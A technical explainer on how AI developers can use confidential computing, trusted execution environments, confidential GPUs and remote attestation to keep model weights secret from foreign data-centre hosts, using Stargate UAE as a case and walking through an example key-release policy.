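# Confidential computing for AI model weights hosted in foreign data centres

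## What is being protected, and from whom?

Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it, by doing the work inside a sealed part of the machine that even the machine's own administrator is meant to be unable to read. An AI company (the developer) can use it to run its model on computers that belong to someone else, possibly in another country, without handing over the model. The developer sends an encrypted copy to the host, the company that operates the data centre and has possession of the machines. The model becomes readable only inside the sealed part, and only after the hardware has produced evidence of what it is and what it is running. Protecting the model from the host is difficult because the host owns the building, installs the firmware and can physically open the servers.

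### What a copy is worth

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief can use them almost at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that building a frontier model from scratch takes data, algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing. Published estimates put the training cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To misuse a stolen model, a thief needs only enough computing to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to drop the refusals that the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted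 at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, for example. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion work, observes that algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents and people, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Processor security can do little to prevent this. Weights form one very large digital object. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, and at two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender, because an unusual transfer of that much data is easier to notice. Much of this advantage disappears when the thief is the host,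 because the encrypted file is already on its disks.

### Why a running model is exposed

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on their way to the data centre and on the host's disks. But when the server starts up, it decrypts the weights into memory and keeps them there for as long as the model is in use.

Inference (running a trained model to get answers) is arithmetic on the model's weights, so the processor needs their actual values. In simplified form, each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and passes the result *Wx* to the next layer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from the constraint that the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights.

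On a normal cloud server, the host runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. A host that wanted the weights could therefore copy them from memory while the model was running, without breaking any encryption.

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the exposure altogether by letting a computer work directly on encrypted numbers. Given the encrypted forms of *W* and *x*, it produces the encrypted form of *Wx*, so the host can run the model without seeing any of the underlying values. But arithmetic on encrypted numbers takes far more computation than ordinary arithmetic, and a frontier model does an enormous amount of arithmetic. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treated full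 decryption as unavoidable. They made that judgement in a footnote, without measurements, and cryptographers may yet overturn it. Until they do, the weights have to be decrypted on the processor that runs the model.

### The sealed part of the machine

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read or change its memory or running code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the properties that make a TEE useful: the operating system cannot reach its memory; debugging tools, which would otherwise let an administrator pause a program and look inside, do not work there; and the hardware can produce a signed statement of what code is running. Software alone cannot give these assurances, because whoever controls the operating system can switch off any protection that is itself software.

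Early TEEs enclosed a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, to create a confidential virtual machine. Developers can move existing software inside with few changes, but this also puts more code within the boundary, and a flaw in any of that code may expose the weights.

Remote attestation lets a developer check from afar which firmware and software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, it computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of each piece it loads. Changing a single byte of the software changes its measurement. The hardware signs the measurements with a secret attestation key, and the developer compares them with the values it expects. This check is useful only while the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false measurements.

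The weight key decrypts the stored weights. The host can always copy the encrypted file, so secrecy depends on who obtains this key. In the usual design, a key-release service checks the machine's attestation and releases the key only if the machine passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief without the key can still store the encrypted weights for years in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

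The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind the standard definitions, aims only to reduce the access of a platform's owner or operator until reading the TEE is "not an economically or logically viable attack". This standard depends largely on whether an attack is worth its cost, so it may be enough against a host that would gain little from the data inside. It may not be enough for frontier weights, which are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the right buyer and which a state may try to steal whatever the cost.

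The protection also covers only one copy of the weights, and only while that copy is in use. If the developer leaves a badly secured backup on another server, a thief will target that instead.

### Three parties, each with something to hide

When a model runs on another company's machines, the developer wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from both the host and the users. The users, such as a hospital sending patient records, want to keep their questions and the model's answers secret from the developer and the host. The host has no secrets of its own at stake in the computation, but its service is easier to sell if it can show the others that it cannot see theirs.

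A system can hide the users' data but leave the weights exposed to the host, do the reverse, or hide both. So a company that advertises "confidential AI" may be promising its customers privacy while saying nothing about who can read the model. When Anthropic publicised the joint paper, it gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference.

The parties also have reason to distrust one another, because the program inside the TEE handles both the weights and the users' data. The developer cannot be sure that a program written and built by the host alone does not copy out the weights, and users cannot be sure that one built by the developer alone does not keep their questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code open to inspection by all parties, with some way to check that the running program matches it.

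### Why weights go abroad

Developers have several reasons to host weights abroad, even though they could avoid the problem by keeping them at home and serving foreign users over the network. Distance adds delay, which matters for voice and other real-time uses. Residency rules require some organisations to keep certain data inside the country, so the model has to run there too. Large AI data centres need amounts of electricity that are hard to find quickly. Governments have also begun to ask AI companies for domestic computing capacity as part of wider deals.

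Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi, shows most of these pressures at once. The partners announced it on 22 May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as the company's first partnership with a government that wants "sovereign AI capability". The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres in return, and OpenAI said the site could serve a 2,000-mile radius holding up to half the world's population. The other attraction is the price of electricity. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, an Emirati newspaper's account of an industry report, gives an estimated price for data centres of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi, against 11 in Dubai. But the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI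 power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the partners' joint announcement, the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, while OpenAI and the American firm Oracle operate it. G42 also pays for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. American companies are therefore to run the machines on Emirati territory, in buildings paid for by a company close to the Emirati state. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would employ the guards and the technicians with access to the racks, a detail that matters a good deal for the safety of the weights.

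According to the industry report that Al Bayan obtained, the first 200 megawatts of the five-gigawatt project were expected to start up in the last quarter of 2026, and would equal about two fifths of all the data centre capacity then operating in the country. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project after the war with Iran (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One option under study is to spread the facilities over several sites, which would make the project harder to destroy from the air but could also increase the number of buildings in which a developer has to protect its weights.

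### How strong an attacker, and how close?

The most widely used scale for weight security ranks attackers by skill and resources. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define its five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely thwart professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts. At SL3, it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. At SL4, it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred a year. At SL5, it can likely thwart most of the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states.

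RAND's scheme introduces confidential computing at SL4, on conditions that include protection against physical attack. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

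A foreign host fits this scale badly because its advantage comes from controlling the site. Many of RAND's measures, such as guarded doors, visitor logs and sweeps for hidden devices, depend on the site's operators being on the developer's side, but a foreign host may employ the guards itself. It is more useful here to grade hosts by what they can access, with each grade including all the powers of the one before.

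The mildest case is the curious administrator, an employee who uses a legitimate login to look where he should not. He acts alone, must avoid being noticed by his employer, and has only the tools his job gives him, though these can be powerful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even where staff cannot log in to a customer's machine, they can still use an administrative layer to shut it down, copy it or change its security settings. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to prevent operator access entirely and had an outside firm review the claim, but customers generally find such promises hard to check for themselves.

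An attacker may have full software control of the host, either because it is the hosting company itself or because it has taken over the company's systems. It controls the hypervisor, the network and the storage, and it chooses which firmware to install and when. TEEs are designed to defend against this attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine around the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Such an attacker can always switch the model off, but cannot read the weights if the hardware works as intended.

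The host that opens servers also has physical access. It can attach a device between a processor and its memory, or chill the memory chips so that they keep their contents long enough to read them elsewhere. An outside spy would have to get past the guards and would then have only minutes, whereas the host can move a server to a workshop, work on it for months, and buy more servers of the same type to practise on. At Stargate UAE, if OpenAI and Oracle really do control the software themselves, the building's owner first becomes a serious worry at this grade.

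The last attacker is a state that seizes the site, by court order or by force. It no longer needs to hide, so detecting it does little to protect the developer, and it can use its best laboratories to attack the seized machines. RAND included armed break-ins and military takeover in its catalogue of attacks, but most of its analysis of state attackers assumed a foreign government stealing in secret. It also warned that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. No public evidence suggests that the UAE plans such a seizure. Its head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November 2026 that data centres must be secured as "sovereign assets from the first design drawing" (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026), but he was talking about defending them. A developer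 with weights in one of these data centres would still want to know what happens to its keys if it has a dispute with the state.

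## How does a confidential GPU keep weights from the host?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Before the model can answer a question, its weights must move from the host's disks to the arithmetic units of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI systems. They pass through the server's main processor (the CPU) and over a connection called PCIe to memory chips mounted beside each GPU. Encryption protects the weights for most of the route, but at the end they are in readable form and other kinds of barrier protect them.

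For Hopper and Blackwell, the two generations of NVIDIA GPU before the current Rubin, the route looks like this:

| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | Key | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's disks and network | Yes | Weight key, under the developer's control | The host lacks the key |
| Main memory of the confidential virtual machine | Yes | A key that the CPU makes for that machine alone | The hypervisor has no way to read the key |
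| Inside the CPU | No | None | The CPU isolates the virtual machine from the hypervisor |
| Transfer buffer and PCIe | Yes | Session keys shared by the virtual machine and the GPU | The host lacks the keys |
| GPU memory | No | None | Access control, and the difficulty of opening the chip package |
| Links between GPUs | No on Hopper; planned for Blackwell | Keys shared by each pair of GPUs, where available | On Hopper, no encryption |
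| GPU arithmetic units | No | None | Same as for GPU memory |

### From the disk into the virtual machine

In the design described in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, the confidential virtual machine fetches the model files itself and unpacks them in protected memory that the host cannot read, so the host's operating system handles only ciphertext. Once the machine has passed attestation and received the weight key, its software decrypts the weights, piece by piece if the machine has less memory than the model needs.

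The weights are now readable inside the CPU, which encrypts them again before writing them to the memory chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It generates a random key for each confidential virtual machine and loads that key into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic to the memory chips. Every memory request carries a number identifying the virtual machine that made it, and the controller uses this number to choose the key. A hypervisor that reads a confidential virtual machine's private memory gets only ciphertext.

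The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, and attackers have exploited this.

The hypervisor controls which physical page of memory each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to, so even if memory is encrypted, it could swap pages or restore an old copy, and perhaps cause the software inside to make a mistake. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records the owner and expected address of every physical page. Suppose the virtual machine has stored something at address A, on page X, and the hypervisor redirects A to page Y. The hypervisor first has to register Y in the table, and the hardware marks every newly registered page as not yet accepted. When the virtual machine next reads A, the processor finds the mark and raises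 a fault. Because the software has already accepted a page for A, the fault is evidence of tampering, and the software should shut down. SEV-SNP also encrypts the processor's registers each time the virtual machine pauses, whereas in AMD's first version of the technology the hypervisor could read them.

Intel's TDX instead relies on a program signed by Intel, the TDX module, which runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor must call the module to give memory to a confidential virtual machine or take it back, and the module itself keeps the machine's private address tables. TDX likewise encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's and Intel's designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details.

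In both, the trust boundary is the edge of the CPU package. The cores, caches and memory controller are inside it, while the memory chips, the PCIe connection, every attached device and all the host's software are outside. Asad and colleagues point out that this design treats the hosting company as hostile when it runs the hypervisor, but relies on the same company not to attack the hardware physically. That assumption is awkward for a developer whose concern is the foreign host itself.

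A host may also be able to get in without attacking the hardware. Many data centres manage their workloads with Kubernetes, a system for starting and supervising programs across many servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can ordinarily use a standard command to open a session as the root user inside a confidential virtual machine. This contradicts NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing shuts out even administrators with full system privileges. If the host employs that administrator, memory encryption does not help, because the session runs on the protected side. The researchers propose releasing keys only to a particular attested program within the virtual machine, and disabling the functions that would let anyone there copy the program's memory. A developer could also keep control of Kubernetes.

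### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

These CPU protections end at the edge of the CPU package. The host controls an ordinary GPU, so an administrator can read its memory and change its settings through windows that the GPU exposes over PCIe. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper generation to close these windows. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which runs NVIDIA's driver and controls the GPU.

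NVIDIA has published overviews of the mode but few specifications. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), in which a team at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the design from patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and their own experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU.

The GPU contains several small security processors, which start in a fixed order. On Hopper, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the firmware of the first, the Foundation Security Processor. On some boards, a separate chip also checks it. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite, the GPU System Processor then starts the Secure Processor, which decrypts or verifies incoming data and wipes memory after use.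 The host can try to install its own firmware, but the GPU will not run it without NVIDIA's signature.

Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU System Processor, using the industry protocol SPDM. The messages pass through the host's hardware without revealing to the host the master secret that the driver and GPU establish. The host also cannot easily pose as the GPU, because NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip and attestation depends on that key. The driver and GPU derive all their working keys from the master secret, and the published list contains 44. Twelve protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and the Secure Processor. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move bulk data such as weights. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions and for two levels of software privilege.

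Confidential mode also puts a firewall between the host and the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's register window, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. About 8% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value with the mode off. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still gave a value. Some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the machine, but NVIDIA has not documented what these 1,042 do, and the team called on the company to explain them. The firewall also blocks the host's window onto the protected part of GPU memory.

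NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, because profiling and debugging tools could use them to learn about the program running on the GPU. A separate developer mode leaves them on, so a developer should not release a weight key to a GPU in that mode. The host can still reset the GPU or move it to another virtual machine, but the Secure Processor deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible again.

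### Across the PCIe connection

A GPU normally fetches data straight from the server's main memory. Here it cannot, because the hardware bars outside devices from a confidential virtual machine's private pages. The weights take a detour through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read:

1. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the buffer.
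2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the block over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks a tag attached to the block, which exposes any alteration, and decrypts the weights into the protected region of GPU memory.

Schambach and colleagues identify the cipher as AES-256-GCM, which both encrypts the data and produces the authentication tag. Each end also advances a counter with every transfer, so the GPU rejects an old block if the host resends it. Three unrelated keys have now encrypted the same weights in turn: the weight key on disk, the virtual machine's memory key, and the session key.

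Without encryption on the PCIe link between host and GPU, the host could read the traffic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

### How much outsiders could confirm

NVIDIA's description would be easier to rely on if others could check it. Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, though their software could attach only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the virtual machine and the GPU, and inspected the staging buffers from the host.

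The team found that the contents of management commands were encrypted, as the design requires, but much of the surrounding information was visible. A host could use the headers and queue positions to follow the progress of commands and sometimes infer their type. It could also alter the queue positions, which might cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands, though the host could not forge new ones. Some signals that report the completion of a task, including the wiping of memory, were unprotected. The team also recorded 4,394 small memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host could roughly estimate a transfer's size from its timing.

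None of these leaks exposed a weight, but a host could use them to learn something about what the GPU is doing, and such a flaw can be part of a larger attack. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers as well as the contents.

The researchers could establish least about the route that the weights take. Programs move weights to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general computation on its chips, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys and intercepted its calls to a standard encryption library. Both observations fit NVIDIA's account. They could not follow the data any further, so they marked the secrecy and integrity of this path as unknown and called their description of it "reasoned speculation". They also could not see inside the GPU's firmware, and in one case an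 NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents assigned the same security tasks to different processors.

A developer that relies on the system today therefore has to trust NVIDIA with the most important step. That trust may well be justified, since NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to get the encryption right. But a large AI developer could reasonably ask to inspect the closed code before sending its weights abroad.

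### Readable weights in GPU memory

The copy engine writes the weights to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. On Hopper and Blackwell, the weights stay there unencrypted. Jain and colleagues describe this memory as access-controlled, meaning that the GPU restricts which requests can read it.

The GPU blocks requests from the host. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected memory region, it can no longer reach memory outside it. Data can leave only through a copy engine, which encrypts it. A faulty program on the GPU therefore cannot easily leak weights to somewhere the host can read them.

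The argument against encrypting GPU memory is about speed. The weights cross PCIe once, when the service starts, but the GPU reads them from its own memory again for each piece of text it produces. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a technical article NVIDIA published in January 2026, gives the Rubin GPU a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times that of Blackwell (about 8 terabytes per second). The Vera CPU, which accompanies Rubin, reaches at most 1.2 terabytes per second. An encryption engine for GPU memory would therefore have to work many times faster than one for CPU memory, without delaying the arithmetic units, and would use chip area and power that could otherwise go to computation. Jain and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive, but they base this on how GPUs work and do not measure it. CPU makers also once had to fit encryption into their memory controllers.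 GPU memory encryption looks feasible, and a chip maker might accept the loss of chip area and power if enough customers asked for it.

A host that wants to read the GPU's memory directly has to get inside the package, because there is no memory socket where it could fit an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An attacker who did obtain a raw copy of the memory could easily interpret it. Jain and colleagues explain that AI software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins.

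CloakLM, a proposed defence that needs no new hardware, scatters the weights across memory so that a raw copy looks like disconnected fragments. The CloakLM paper presents this as a way to make attacks harder and says it cannot withstand an attacker who controls the operating system or hypervisor beneath the model, so it could complement a confidential GPU but not replace one.

### When the model needs several GPUs

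One terabyte of weights does not fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take up more than twelve of them. Eight H200s, a later Hopper model with 141 gigabytes each, could hold the weights with little room left for anything else. The GPUs then have to exchange results constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips.

Hopper does not encrypt these exchanges. According to a 2025 NVIDIA presentation cited by Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's multi-GPU arrangement, Protected PCIe mode, encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve performance. Jain and colleagues state the opposite, that Hopper and Blackwell both encrypt NVLink within a confidential group. The first account is more convincing because it specifies the operating mode and the reason, although Gu and colleagues could not test it on their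 own server.

While a model runs, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, and the weights largely stay where they are. This reduces the exposure of the weights but does not eliminate it. Someone who collects enough different inputs *x* to a layer, along with the matching outputs *Wx*, can find the weights *W* by solving a set of simultaneous equations. Real traffic contains only some of these values, which makes the calculation much harder. Software may also send weights directly over NVLink when it loads a model or moves parts of it between GPUs.

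Encryption between GPUs, where available, follows the same pattern as encryption of transfers from the CPU. Each pair of GPUs shares keys. The sender encrypts the data into a small unprotected area of its own memory, and the receiver copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected region. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell.

### Direct access to protected memory

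The staging buffer is slow because the CPU has to encrypt everything in software. It also requires NVIDIA's programmers to decide item by item what to protect, which helps explain the exposed headers and signals. Chip makers have designed a replacement that lets an approved GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both use TDISP, an industry protocol for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines and detaching them.

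The host first assigns the GPU to the virtual machine. A trusted component on the CPU side then gets the GPU's identity and firmware measurements from a matching component in the GPU, checks them, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the PCIe hardware at each end encrypts the link. Under TDX Connect, trusted messages also carry a special mark, and the circuit that controls devices' access to memory lets the GPU reach only the pages of the virtual machine that accepted it.

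The weights can then move from the virtual machine's memory to the GPU without a staging buffer or software encryption. Commands and completion signals can also stay in private memory, which should close many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. However, direct access enlarges the trusted computing base on the CPU side. A GPU with compromised firmware could now read the virtual machine's memory, whereas before it received only what the software sent. The weights also remain readable in the GPU's own memory.

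Linux did not gain its first support for link encryption and device authentication until February 2026. At that point, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only the staging buffer, according to the driver release notes that Gu and colleagues consulted.

### What Vera Rubin changes

Vera Rubin, which combines the Rubin GPU with the Vera CPU, is the first NVIDIA system designed to protect a whole rack as one unit. NVIDIA lists its chips as in full production. According to the article on the platform, the protection relies on four technologies: TDISP, PCIe link encryption, encryption of the direct connection between Vera and Rubin, and NVLink encryption. If these work as NVIDIA describes, a terabyte of weights could be split across four Rubin GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, without crossing any link in readable form.

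All four technologies protect data as it moves or govern how devices connect, and none encrypts the GPU's memory. NVIDIA calls the result a "fully encrypted" execution environment and explains the term by referring to the paths between CPUs, GPUs and other devices, though a buyer might take it to include the memory. The list of technologies may be incomplete, so Rubin could still encrypt its memory. Until NVIDIA says explicitly that it does, a developer should assume that Rubin holds weights in readable form, as its predecessors do.

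The CPU also matters, because the GPU's confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's comparison of its two CPUs lists confidential computing as "supported" on Vera and "NA" on Grace, the CPU in its Blackwell racks. A Grace-based rack therefore appears unable to provide the full chain of protection, even though its GPUs have the necessary features. A Blackwell GPU can provide it in a server with suitable Intel or AMD processors, so a developer promised "Blackwell" capacity abroad should ask which CPU comes with it.

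### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Before Hopper, researchers tried to extend a CPU's protection to GPUs that had none of their own. Two of the proposals that Gu and colleagues review, Graviton and HIX, required hardware changes. Graviton changed the processor that receives the GPU's commands, but researchers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's designs are closed. HIX changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

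Other teams kept the GPU hardware unchanged and used a trusted program on the CPU as an intermediary. SAGE runs a program inside SGX, Intel's early single-program TEE, to verify that the GPU is running the right code. Honeycomb analyses GPU programs before they run and admits only those it can show to be safe. Either approach may help against a rogue program or another customer on the same machine. But neither gives the GPU its own hardware key or a firewall against its owner, so a host with access to the server could bypass the trusted program and read the weights from the GPU.

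Chips other than NVIDIA's can also have native protection. Researchers have built confidential computing into Graphcore's AI processors, where they had more freedom to change the hardware. But a developer that spreads a model over several kinds of chip has to check each one, because Jain and colleagues warn that a single unprotected machine or accelerator in the group breaks the protection.

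## How does the developer decide that a remote machine may have the weight key?

A host can leave confidential mode switched off, or start different software from what it promised. A developer in another country cannot inspect the server, so it has to rely on evidence that arrives over the host's own network. Each time a machine starts up and requests the weight key, the key-release service checks this evidence to determine whether to release the key.

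### From start-up to key

The evidence begins with measured boot. When the host launches the confidential virtual machine, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents before any of its software runs, and each stage of the software then hashes the next one before starting it. Intel's TDX keeps the later hashes in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a measurement *m* to a register whose value is *R*, TDX replaces *R* with

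*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. The final value depends on every item and on the order in which the items loaded, so a malicious program cannot remove its own entry afterwards. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, part of the company's guide to running proprietary models on customers' premises, the measurements should cover the bootloader, the kernel, the drivers, the inference server (the program that runs the model) and any configuration that matters to the release decision.

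The verifier, the part of the key-release service that checks evidence, then sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The reply has to include this number. Otherwise the host could record a good reply, change the software and send the old reply again. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* ties the CPU's evidence, the GPU's evidence and the software measurements to the same nonce.

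Next, the software inside the virtual machine creates a single-use key pair. The private key stays in the TEE's memory, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The software asks the CPU for a signed report containing the measurements, the firmware versions and whether debugging is on. The report also has a short field for data the software chooses, which it fills with a hash of the nonce and the public key. The CPU signs the report with its attestation key, which links the public key to that software on that chip.

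The driver collects a similar report from each GPU, which signs it with an attestation key derived from its identity key. A good GPU report proves little by itself. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can check both kinds of report, therefore recommends checking them together.

To check that a signature comes from a real chip, the verifier follows a chain of certificates. The chip's certificate contains its public key and is signed with an intermediate key, whose own certificate is signed with the vendor's root key. The verifier already has the public half of the root key. One chain leads to Intel or AMD and another to NVIDIA, and the verifier also checks that the vendor has not revoked any certificate in either chain. None of these checks would detect a report signed with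 a stolen attestation key.

Genuine chips can run bad software, so the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA publishes the expected values for each version of its GPU firmware and driver. The developer calculates the values for the virtual machine's image from its own build of the image.

Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online verifier. It then combines the results in a signed token, which in Intel's example expires after five minutes. If NVIDIA's verifier does not respond, Intel issues no token, so a fault at NVIDIA in California may prevent a server in Abu Dhabi from loading its model. Customers can run the GPU check locally, but they still need NVIDIA's reference values and certificate information.

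A valid token can still report security problems with the machine, so validity alone is not enough reason to release the key. In Intel's example, the GPUs pass every check, but the token marks the CPU's firmware as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. Intel's service reports the problem and leaves the decision to whoever receives the token. Several of Intel's sample policies check only the GPUs. Intel presents them as parts to be combined, and a developer that used only one of these would accept the machine in the example.

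If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the weight key with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but cannot read it, because the private key exists only inside the TEE. If the host substituted its own public key, that key would not match the hash in the CPU's signed report.

### Two layers of keys

A key service holds its secrets most safely if they never leave it, but it would be impractical to send a terabyte of weights through the service every time a server started. Envelope encryption solves this with two keys. The developer encrypts the weights *W* with the weight key *K*, and then encrypts *K* with a wrapping key *M*, which stays inside the key service. The host stores both results:

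E*ₖ*(*W*), about a terabyte, and E*ₘ*(*K*), a few dozen bytes.

At start-up, the TEE sends its attestation and the small item to the key service. The service uses *M* to recover *K* from the item, encrypts *K* with the one-time public key and returns the result. The TEE can then decrypt the weights locally.

The developer can replace the wrapping key without encrypting the terabyte of weights again. But a new wrapping key does not help once *K* itself has leaked, because the host already has the encrypted weights on its disks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. They also point out that a cipher can safely encrypt only so much data under one key, and that weights are large enough for this limit to matter in practice.

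### A release policy and five requests

Suppose a developer has one server abroad, built to the configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. It has two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. Each virtual machine gets one GPU, which is enough for the model in this example. The developer might write the following policy.

Release the weight key only if:

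- **Chips:** the CPU and GPU are among those whose identities the developer recorded before delivery, and their certificates lead to AMD and NVIDIA without a revocation.
- **Firmware:** the CPU's SEV-SNP firmware is version 1.55 or later, the NVIDIA driver is version 580 or later, and the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.
- **Software:** the virtual machine's launch measurement equals the value for the approved image.
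- **Debugging:** it is off on both the virtual machine and the GPU.
- **GPU mode:** the GPU is in full confidential mode, not developer mode.
- **Freshness:** the evidence contains the nonce that the verifier has just sent.

The condition on chips is stricter than NVIDIA's template, which specifies chip models but not individual chips. The stricter condition prevents the host from using another server of the same type. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

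| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The server restarts with the approved image after a power cut | Grant | Every condition holds |
| 2. The host's engineers add a remote login to the image to diagnose a fault | Refuse | The launch measurement has changed |
| 3. The host installs SEV-SNP firmware 1.54 and starts the approved image | Refuse | The firmware is too old |
| 4. The host starts the approved image with the GPU in developer mode | Refuse | The GPU's performance counters are on |
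| 5. The host moves the server to a workshop, attaches an interposer to its memory and starts the approved image | Grant | The chips, firmware and software are all as approved |

Request 5 succeeds because the policy can test only what the chips report. Intel's sample token, for instance, identifies each GPU individually but has no field for the building the GPU is in or for equipment attached to the memory. The developer would have to get evidence about the location and any attached equipment from people or devices at the site.

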